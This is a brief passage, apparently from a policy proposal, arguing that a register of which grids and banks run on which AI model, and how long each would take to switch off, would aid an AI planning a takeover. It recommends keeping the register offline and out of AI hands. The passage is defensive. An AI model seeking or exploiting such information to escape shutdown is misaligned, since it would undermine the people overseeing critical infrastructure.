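The register would also be very useful to an AI planning a takeover, because it would show which grids and banks ran on which model and how long each would take to switch it off. The regulator should therefore not let an AI maintain the register, keep the full version on machines with no network connection, and publish only the range of margins.
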